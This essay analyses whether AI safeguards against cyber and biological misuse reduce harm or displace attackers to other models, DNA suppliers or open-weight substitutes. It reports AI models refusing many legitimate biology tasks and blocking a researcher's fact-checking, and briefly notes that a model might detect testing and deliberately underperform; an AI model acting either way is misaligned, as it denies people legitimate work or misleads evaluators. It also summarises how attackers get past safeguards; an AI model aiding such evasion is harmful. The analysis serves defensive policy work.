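Hackers can use AI at so many points in an attack that a refusal at one may barely interrupt the rest. Anthropic argues that people worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about how it helps across the whole operation. A Russian espionage group, for example, used AI to research its targets, break into their accounts, sort the stolen data and keep its access.

None of the attacks in the September report depended on an entirely new technique. The main change was that AI let individuals or small groups do work that had previously taken a team. An attacker who loses this help can often continue by hand, more slowly and against fewer victims. That reduces harm, but a record of whether each attack succeeded would not show this.

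Anthropic's most dramatic cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts hacking techniques into 14 broad tactics, such as gathering information and stealing data. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics, and the typical account used it for 16 different techniques.

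Most of this help came early in an attack. More than two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5 percent) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 were rated riskier on average, with a score of 56 out of 100 compared with 47 for all the accounts.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. Tool development became 12 percent less common and phishing 9 percent less common, while searching for accounts inside a network became 9 percent more common and automated data theft 6 percent more common.

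The study gives little evidence that safeguards pushed attackers from the early stages to the later ones. It compares two groups of banned accounts, not the same people before and after a refusal, and it doesn't test whether changes in the safeguards caused the shift. AI models also became much better at working on their own during that year, which would produce the same pattern. And an attacker has to get into a network before stealing data from it, so more help with the later stages doesn't mean that anyone had abandoned the earlier ones.

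The rise in risk scores is uncertain too. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. They included only accounts they had enough detail about, which probably leaves out people who asked a few questions and left. The scores also depend partly on Anthropic's own classifiers and on Claude's assessment of each attacker's skill, so the company uses its own tools both to measure the threat and to block it.

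A better test would follow the same attackers through a change in the safeguards. Anthropic has since introduced real-time blocking of some cyber requests on its most capable models. It could count what known attackers asked for in the months before and after, and other companies could do the same for the accounts they could match. The results would be much closer to the before-and-after studies that criminologists use.

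## How good are the substitutes for a guarded AI model?

Company records show that some blocked users switch to another model. They don't show how much help those users lose by switching, which determines how much the block achieves.

How much an attacker loses by switching from a guarded model depends on whether the substitute will answer him and how good its answers are. A rival company's best model may be just as capable but refuse the same requests. No company can cut him off from an open-weight model on his own computer, but that model is usually somewhat less capable. A textbook has no safeguards, but he can't show it a photograph of a failed experiment and get suggestions about what went wrong. Nobody seems to have compared all of these on the same tasks, so the estimate for each has to come from a different kind of study.

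### Other companies' models

When one leading model refuses a user, the obvious substitute is another company's model, and some users have already switched. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. FAR.AI expects an attacker to try several models until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one he can misuse. If he already knows which model to choose, the best-route rule applies, and strengthening the best-guarded model doesn't affect him.

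Companies also differ in how often their models notice a hazard. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent. They used 46 fictional research tasks that concealed a biological hazard and 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published work. The strictest combination refused 62 percent of the hazardous tasks and the most lenient refused 1 percent, so someone who switched from the first to the second would get 99 percent of them answered instead of 38 percent.

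That difference is large, but it doesn't show that some companies chose to allow dangerous work, because the hazards were hidden and a model that answered may have missed them. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since models also refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks.

Even good safeguards often fail against people who keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* found in late 2025 that models were getting better at resisting attacks, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had only about a 7 percent chance of success. A company that sees ten suspicious attempts from one account can close the account, but if the attacker spreads them evenly over five companies, each company sees only two.

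The report adds that it is still uncertain how well safeguards work in practice, partly because developers release models too quickly for anyone to evaluate them under realistic conditions. It also cites some evidence that the cost of getting past safeguards is falling relative to the cost of building and maintaining them.

Sometimes the substitutes are guarded too. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research. He got refusals from nearly every model he tried and eventually did the checking himself. Turner has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, so his own knowledge was a good substitute, and the refusals mainly slowed him down. He also had no reason to disguise what he was doing. His experience is therefore better evidence of the burden on legitimate users than of what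 a determined attacker could get.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models by how long ago the best closed models had the same scores. The research group Epoch AI collects several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag for hacking and other cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

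| Source | Ability measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose by a month, while AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, had shrunk. A single strong release can change either figure. The four-month average lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an attacker who switches to a substitute loses some ability.

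None of the estimates covers biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, methods for making open-weight models resist misuse are still immature, but removing dangerous material from the training data shows some promise. If developers did this thoroughly, open-weight models could lag further behind in dangerous biology than in other subjects.

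The lag limits how long a block can keep a particular ability out of reach. Suppose a closed model first gains a dangerous ability in January, and its developer blocks that ability from the first day. An open-weight model can do the same thing in May if the lag is four months, or in August if it is seven. After that, the block may still stop people who don't bother to switch, and it may alert the developer to suspicious users, but it no longer withholds the ability from someone who can run the open-weight model. If the lag is four months, a developer that waits until April to add the safeguard gains only one month.

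By May, however, the best closed models will probably have improved again. Safeguards can therefore keep attackers a few months behind the best models for as long as open-weight models lag closed ones, even though they can't protect any one ability for long. Being a few months behind matters a great deal if only the newest models can help with a catastrophic attack, but hardly at all if last year's models were good enough. A model that trails the best closed models by half a year can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that one such open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

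A few months is also a short time to build other defences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a race between defenders and adversaries in which the defenders have an 11 percent chance of winning if the adversaries take three months on average. That chance would rise to 14 percent if the average were four months and to 20 percent if it were seven, so the defenders would still usually lose.

Some attackers will have to wait longer than the lag suggests. The best open-weight models may be too large for an ordinary computer, and a company that rents an attacker a more powerful one could notice him. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year. A block may therefore delay an attacker who insists on privacy by closer to a year than four months.

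The lag also gives a rough way to judge a fallback, the weaker model that answers blocked requests. If open-weight models lag in biology by about as much as they do on average, a fallback six months behind the best model gives an attacker little he couldn't get from one of them. A fallback only two months behind may be the best help available to him, so its own safeguards matter more.

### What if no AI model will help?

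If every AI model refused to help, an attacker could still use search engines, textbooks and instructional videos, or ask someone who knows the subject. Researchers estimate what AI adds to most of these sources by comparing volunteers given both AI and the internet with volunteers given only the internet. RAND's planning exercise and OpenAI's experiment, both from 2024, found no significant difference between the groups, but the models they tested are now far out of date.

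Newer models make a large difference to written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on tasks from eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design and programming exercises that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it throughout.

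Novices' accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and more than 17 percent with AI as well. The overall estimate is a 4.2-fold improvement, with an uncertainty range of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But this comparison favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

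AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of the models. Safeguards don't seem to have been the reason, since nearly 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. They could use models from several companies, so if one model refused a request, they could try another.

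If these results carried over to real attacks, withholding all AI help would remove most of a novice's ability to plan, but withholding one model would do much less because the others would still be available. A trial that compares people using AI with people using only the internet therefore gives an upper limit on the value of any single company's block. To estimate that value, researchers would have to compare people who can use the guarded model's full abilities with people who have only the best remaining substitute.

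### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public test of whether AI helps novices carry out biology experiments, rather than just plan them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

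The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each had to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory and find out which materials and methods to use, with safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the difference between the two groups is a reasonable estimate of the most that perfect classifiers on all three companies' models could have prevented at the time.

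AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). But with only nine successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The margin of error runs from a 75 percent reduction in the chance of success to 2.6 times the chance without AI.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 and 63 percent succeeded, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of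 them.

Pooled across all five tasks, the trial's results suggest that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.6. If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of three necessary tasks, then by the product rule it would nearly triple the chance of completing the whole sequence. The trial found no sign of such a gain, but it was too small to rule out one almost that large.

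If blocking help with growing the cells lowered an attacker's chance of success at that step from 69 to 55 percent and changed nothing else, then by the product rule his chance of completing an attack that required the step would fall by a fifth. That reduction would be useful, but much smaller than the fourfold difference in the study of written problems might suggest.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting about 19 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 percent to succeed with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help.

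Several features of the trial also limit what it shows about attackers. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. They also blocked email and messaging and didn't let anyone post questions on forums, so the trial can't show how well a knowledgeable friend could replace an AI model. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

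### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing the work. If so, better AI advice might not help novices much, so blocking it might not hinder them much either.

Another explanation is that the advice was bad. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for a task that began with planning on a computer and continued at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had planned the task correctly, and because only 12 finished, practical skill had looked like the main obstacle.

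Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent from the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who got the plan right were probably also better at lab work. But it suggests that poor advice, and not only poor lab skills, kept the success rate low.

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also cope better with badly worded questions, which matters most to people who don't know what to ask. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. Old transcripts alone aren't enough to estimate how much more, because a person with a correct plan can still fail at the lab work.

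In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse, and that biosecurity professionals may rely on it too heavily. They and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their judgement is well informed, but people with long experience can forget how hard the basics were, and few of the novices in the trial completed the central tasks with or without AI. The trial does give their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder for novices.

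### From test scores to real risk

A model can score extremely well on biology tests without helping a beginner much. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The models in that summer's laboratory trial included o3, but the AI group completed the central tasks no more often than the internet group.

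Turner's review is mainly about this gap. It examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. One reason for the distance is that experts write test questions with the right terms and the relevant facts, whereas a novice may leave out the detail that matters. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, and then has to act on it with real equipment.

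The scores can be misleading. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a model's score will be too high if its training data included the answers, and could be too low if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Even an accurate score on textbook questions is only loosely related to the ability to coach someone through laboratory work.

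Many tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies assess biological risk and found that models had quickly reached high scores on all the publicly described tests, including tests of practical laboratory skills. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many test questions no longer provide useful information. But some hard questions still do, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

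This makes it hard to judge substitutes. If two models both score 95 percent on an easy test, an attacker who switches from one to the other appears to lose nothing, even if the original model is much better at difficult work. But a large difference in scores may not matter much if the attacker can't turn the extra knowledge into results. Estimates of the open-weight lag have the same weakness because they also come from test scores.

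Laboratory trials avoid some of these problems, but the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that a large trial costs millions and is out of date as soon as the next model appears. It describes a proposal to record in detail how participants use AI in a few expensive trials, then identify test questions that predict where they succeed or fail. Researchers could test each new model on those questions at little cost. Testing open-weight models and fallbacks the same way would give a better idea of what a blocked user loses.

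Even a measured improvement in laboratory skill doesn't show how much the danger has increased. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That would follow if, for example, novices account for a quarter of the present risk, the risk from them rises fivefold and the rest stays the same. The forecast is only an informed guess. Before seeing the results of the laboratory trial, forecasters and experts expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and both estimates were much too high.

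### Novices and experts

The same substitute can be poor for a novice and adequate for an expert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 0.15 chance of completing a difficult step with the best closed model and a 0.10 chance with an open-weight model, while an expert's chances are 0.70 and 0.68. If the best model is blocked and both switch to the open-weight one, the novice loses a third of his chance and the expert loses about 3 percent. If 100 novices and 10 experts attempt the step, the block prevents, on average, five successes by novices and 0.2 by experts. A safeguard could therefore work well against novices and barely affect experts.

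There is some evidence that novices lose more from a weaker model. Mid-2025 models often misled participants in the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot wrong answers. The heaviest AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than the lightest.

That protection is probably shrinking. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology too, the best open-weight models in December 2026 are about as good as closed models from May to August. A novice whom a leading model refuses could then get better advice from an open-weight model than the advice that held people back in 2025.

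Experts need less help than novices but can do more with it. They can ask precise questions, notice mistakes and fill gaps from memory, so a somewhat weaker model may serve them almost as well as the best one. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, access to a chatbot raised the accuracy scores of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and those of students by 0.25 points, although neither gain was statistically significant. Experts can also ask colleagues or, for some work, use specialised design tools.

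The exception would be an ability that only the newest models have. An expert who needs it has no good substitute until other models have it too, so a block could hinder him more than it hinders a novice who wouldn't know how to use the ability. Anthropic's wide boundary is meant for this situation. The laboratory trial can't show how common the situation is, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

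## Where would the next safeguard reduce risk most?

A defender with limited time and money can reduce risk in several ways. An AI company can strengthen an existing block or extend it to more of the attack steps that the same model could help with. Companies or governments can set a minimum standard for all models, guard physical chokepoints such as DNA orders, or arrange for AI companies and suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Governments can also prepare for attacks that succeed.

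According to the formula for net effect, a safeguard's value depends on how many blocked attackers find a substitute and how harmful that substitute is. Its value also depends on how much it hinders legitimate users and which attackers it stops, because a few capable attackers may account for most of the danger.

Groups of experts tend to recommend a mix of safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that its experts agreed on the value of layered defences across AI models and biology suppliers. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose 22 participants made similarly varied proposals. This is reasonable advice for a government with a large budget, but it leaves open which safeguard should come first.

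### What do forecasters expect safeguards to achieve?

The most direct estimate of what a combination of safeguards could do comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

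The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

The survey also described a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate for that scenario was 1.25 percent, and it fell to 0.4 percent with two measures in place. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary, describes the first as strong safeguards on the leading models combined with a requirement that developers keep those models closed, and the second as a legal duty for DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders. Together, the measures removed about 90 percent of the estimated risk that AI had added.

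The 0.4 percent figure doesn't show which measure did more. It also assumes limits on releasing capable open-weight models, but developers are still free to release them. Without those limits, better classifiers and mandatory screening would probably achieve less.

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' forecasts were right, the risk had already risen fivefold. The institute planned to ask the same people again, according to TIME.

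A later survey of different people suggests a smaller change. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar outbreak after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, and their median estimate was still 0.3 percent. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

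The comparison is rough, because the panels differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that forecasters care less about a test score than the 2025 panel expected, and more about practical skill. The later panel's median estimate was 1.3 percent if half of the novices with AI completed the central tasks in a repeat of the trial, close to the earlier panel's 1.25 percent for its influenza scenario.

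These figures are all too imprecise to base a budget on. In the later panel's initial survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

### Should one company do more, or should all companies do the same?

Improving a safeguard that already works well achieves little if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have equally capable models and an attacker tries each model once. Four of the models each have a 2 percent chance of helping him, and the fifth has a 60 percent chance. He has a 63 percent chance of getting help from at least one. If the first four companies all cut their models' chance of helping to 1 percent, his overall chance falls only to 62 percent. If the fifth company instead cuts its model's chance to 2 percent, his overall chance falls to 10 percent.

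FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for this reason in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Voluntary agreements may not bring the least careful companies up to the standard. The accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in October 2026 calls for monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but companies still largely decide what their safeguards look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

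Blocking more steps in one model hinders attackers who change their plans, but not those who switch to another model. It also hinders honest biologists much more than a narrower block would, unless trusted access works well.

A narrow standard that every company follows will usually prevent more harm than very broad restrictions at one company. The exception is when only one company's model has an ability and even experts have no good substitute for it yet.

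### How many DNA suppliers need to screen?

Screening DNA orders affects attackers whichever AI model they used. The Institute for Progress think tank's guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this is currently the best physical step to protect. Almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals what the customer is trying to do, unlike an order for ordinary laboratory equipment. Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home. Only about 200 companies sell it, and about 70 percent of them are in the United States, China or the European Union, so a few governments could cover most of the market.

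Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide, so they aren't neutral. They and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who might be deterred, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get caught, or try again. In their model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent made almost no difference. The benefits grew quickly once the share passed 50 or 60 percent, and the guide recommends aiming for more than 80 percent.

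A much simpler calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, and suppliers that screen orders catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that half of the attackers who are caught stop, because the police intervene or they lose their nerve, and the rest try again.

| Suppliers that screen | Attackers who eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
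| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 32% |

Going from 10 to 20 percent stops five more attackers per 100, while going from 80 to 90 percent stops 12 more. A government that gives up halfway because early efforts achieved little would miss most of the benefit.

These results depend on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP's guide advises against publishing a list of those that do. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. In American cities that introduced LoJack, fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, but thieves couldn't tell which ones, so car theft fell sharply and owners without it benefited too.

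The comparison with LoJack is probably too favourable. LoJack led the police to people who stole cars repeatedly, but someone planning a biological attack may place only a few orders. It is also hard to hide which companies screen orders when scientists with federal grants have to buy from them. A national law largely avoids this problem, because an attacker must assume that any supplier in the country might screen. State laws would be easier to "route around", as The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns.

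The cost to legitimate customers is small. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), screening software is generally cheap, and the larger expense is paying skilled staff to review doubtful orders. IFP's guide cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $70 to $210 for a typical gene-length order. It also cites British research estimating £3.50 of benefit per £1 spent on mandatory screening. That benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on the assumed risk of one.

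### What should happen after a refusal?

Screening works much better if a refused customer can't try again unnoticed. In the simple calculation, if nobody stopped after a refusal, every attacker would eventually find a supplier that didn't screen or made a mistake. With 80 percent of suppliers screening, the success rate would fall from 44 to 28 percent if every refusal ended the attempt, a larger drop than getting another 10 percent of suppliers to screen would produce.

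Harvard's Belfer Center has published a proposal to make suppliers report customers who fail a legitimacy check. Such reports could also correct an old imbalance between screening customers and screening sequences. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the group that wrote the US government's 2010 screening guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group did much less work on customers' intentions than on lists of dangerous sequences.

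Warnings become more useful when AI companies and DNA suppliers combine them. Suppose that one biologist in 100,000 is malicious, and that an AI company's monitoring has a 50 percent chance of flagging that person but also flags 1 percent of honest biologists. Investigators would get about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. If a DNA supplier's check were just as accurate, and investigators looked only at people flagged by both, they would get about 40 false alarms for every real one.

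This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But an honest virologist is likely to set off both, so the improvement would be smaller. Requiring two flags also halves the chance of catching the malicious biologist, from 50 to 25 percent, so investigators shouldn't ignore a very strong warning from one company.

Most users would lose only some privacy if companies shared warnings. But a scientist whom one company flags by mistake could suffer heavily, because every other company might then suspect them too. IFP's guide suggests a credential that researchers could earn once and then use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. That would save honest scientists from repeating checks, and it could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would notice.

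### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks protect people from any attacker who releases a contagious disease, including a government with its own scientists. They don't restrict legitimate users. An attacker might switch to a weapon that doesn't spread from person to person, but such a weapon would usually kill far fewer people.

The main drawback is that better defences take time. IFP's guide notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The guide therefore describes screening as a way to buy time until better defences are ready.

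Resilience is even more important against cyberattacks, which don't have a physical chokepoint like DNA orders. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends starting with the software that runs critical services such as hospitals, power and water, and with widely used open-source programs that no large company looks after. Many of their maintainers have very little money for security. A more ambitious option is to use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent some common flaws. Rescorla thinks this may now be affordable, but it isn't clear how secure the new programs would be, because people can't easily review so much code.

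For biological attacks, the six options compare roughly as follows.

| Option | How easily attackers can get around it | Likely substitute | Whom it mainly stops | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen an existing block | Easily, if another model will help | Same plan, similar help | Novices who don't look further | Low if the classifier becomes more accurate |
| Cover more steps in one model | Easily, unless the ability is unique to that model | Same plan, similar or weaker help | Novices, and experts who need a unique ability | High without trusted access |
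| Minimum standard for all companies | With an open-weight model | Same plan, help that is some months behind | People who can't or won't run their own model | Moderate |
| Screen DNA orders | Hard if most suppliers screen | Often a smaller attack | Anyone who has to buy DNA | Low |
| Share warning signs | By avoiding every company that takes part | Same plan, fewer helpers | People who keep trying | Some privacy, and a risk of false suspicion |
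| Build resilience | By choosing a different kind of harm | Often a smaller attack | Anyone planning a pandemic, including states | Almost none, but high public spending |

Based on this comparison, the best next step against biological attacks is probably to get most DNA suppliers to screen orders and report the customers they refuse. For AI models, raising the weakest safeguards to a common minimum should usually come before strengthening the best ones. Work on resilience shouldn't wait for either, because it takes the longest.

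A single AI company can't change its rivals' safeguards or make DNA suppliers screen orders. But it can pay for screening tools, share its warnings and support legislation, which may reduce the risk more than another small improvement to its own classifier.

### Nonproliferation or resilience?

The choice between these measures reflects a larger disagreement about whether society should try to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people or adapt to their having it.

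In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue for AI nonproliferation by analogy with controls on nuclear materials. Governments would license and track advanced AI chips, and chips could shut down if smuggled. Companies would protect their models from theft by terrorists and employees. Models available to the public would have strong safeguards, with looser ones for verified researchers.

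Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want countries to agree not to release the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities. They would presume that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its model to do serious harm. This would give careless companies a reason to improve without the government telling them which safeguards to use.

Toner replies that indefinite nonproliferation would be ineffective and "freedom-damaging". The computing power needed for any fixed ability keeps falling, so authorities would have to watch more and more people. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest data centres, but they can't stop someone running eight chips in a basement. Toner would put most of the effort into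 resilience.

In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and she admits that the time gained may be too short to prevent a catastrophe. They mainly disagree about how long governments should try to delay the spread, and how much surveillance and control that would justify.

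Rescorla is more pessimistic about prevention than Toner and thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. Open-weight models are already good enough for many attacks, nobody can withdraw them, and people planning a crime will ignore a ban. At best, safeguards force well-funded attackers to provide their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He therefore expects most of the defence against biological and chemical weapons to be physical, such as restricting materials and detecting attempts to buy them.

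Rescorla describes two physicists with doctorates who designed plausible nuclear weapons from published literature. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder. But he says laboratory technique is a bigger obstacle with biological and chemical weapons, so advice from AI could matter more there. That weakens the case for relying on physical controls alone.

The best reply to Rescorla is that most people aren't sophisticated attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. At the illustrative rates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 61 percent of sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute within a year of a developer withholding a model, compared with about half of defenders and hardly any opportunists.

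A safeguard that keeps novices from becoming dangerous would be very valuable even if it never stopped an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel thought the risk of a major outbreak would more than quadruple if AI enabled half of novices to complete the central laboratory tasks.

This reply has a weakness, because a novice doesn't have to remove the safeguards himself. Rescorla notes that modified versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available. A novice still has to find one and get it running, and its advice may be worse than that of the best closed models, but these obstacles could shrink.

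Delay can also hurt defenders. At the paper's illustrative rates, defenders take about 17 months on average to find a substitute and sophisticated adversaries take about 13, so withholding a model from everyone gives the adversaries an advantage. Giving defenders early access can reverse this, but only if they build their protections in time. Each release policy the paper compared, from tightly controlled to almost unrestricted access, came out best under some assumptions.

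### How could a developer tell whether a block displaced misuse?

A developer that wants to know whether a new classifier displaced misuse needs to start measuring before the classifier blocks anything. It can run the classifier silently for a few weeks and record which requests would have been blocked. Otherwise the figures from before and after the change won't be comparable, because the classifier will detect requests that the developer used to miss.

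The developer can then check whether users it blocks ask its weaker models, including any fallback model, for the same help, and whether people it has banned return with new accounts. Other AI companies can report whether the same people have turned up on their services, and DNA suppliers can report suspicious orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer blocks 200 accounts it has good reason to think are malicious. In the next three months, 50 of the users seek the same help from the developer's weaker models, 20 return with new accounts, and 30 appear in other companies' reports. The other 100 can't be traced. The share who switched is between 50 percent, if all the untraced users gave up, and 100 percent, if they all found help without being detected.

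Suppose tests show that the substitutes are, on average, 70 percent as harmful as the original help. The block then reduced expected harm by 30 percent if everyone switched to a substitute, and by 65 percent if only half did. That range is wide, but it is more informative than a count of refusals, and the block did some good in either case. The estimate assumes that the users who disappeared were no more dangerous than the others, which may be wrong because skilled attackers are harder to trace.

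*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends judging substitutes by how long each group of users would take to find an adequate one. Authorised testers with different levels of skill could provide some evidence. The paper also recommends measuring how far a safeguard deters misuse separately from how much it hinders legitimate work. A company could ask scientists it has blocked whether they gave up, applied for trusted access or went to a competitor. Their answers would show how convenient the alternatives are, although scientists with a deadline may behave differently from people planning an attack.

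Reports from other companies also need a comparison with misuse the block didn't affect, such as fraud. If a rival's reports of biological misuse rise by 30 percent after the block and its reports of fraud rise by 25 percent in the same period, the rival has probably just become better at detecting misuse. Without the fraud figure, the rise in biological misuse reports would look like displacement.

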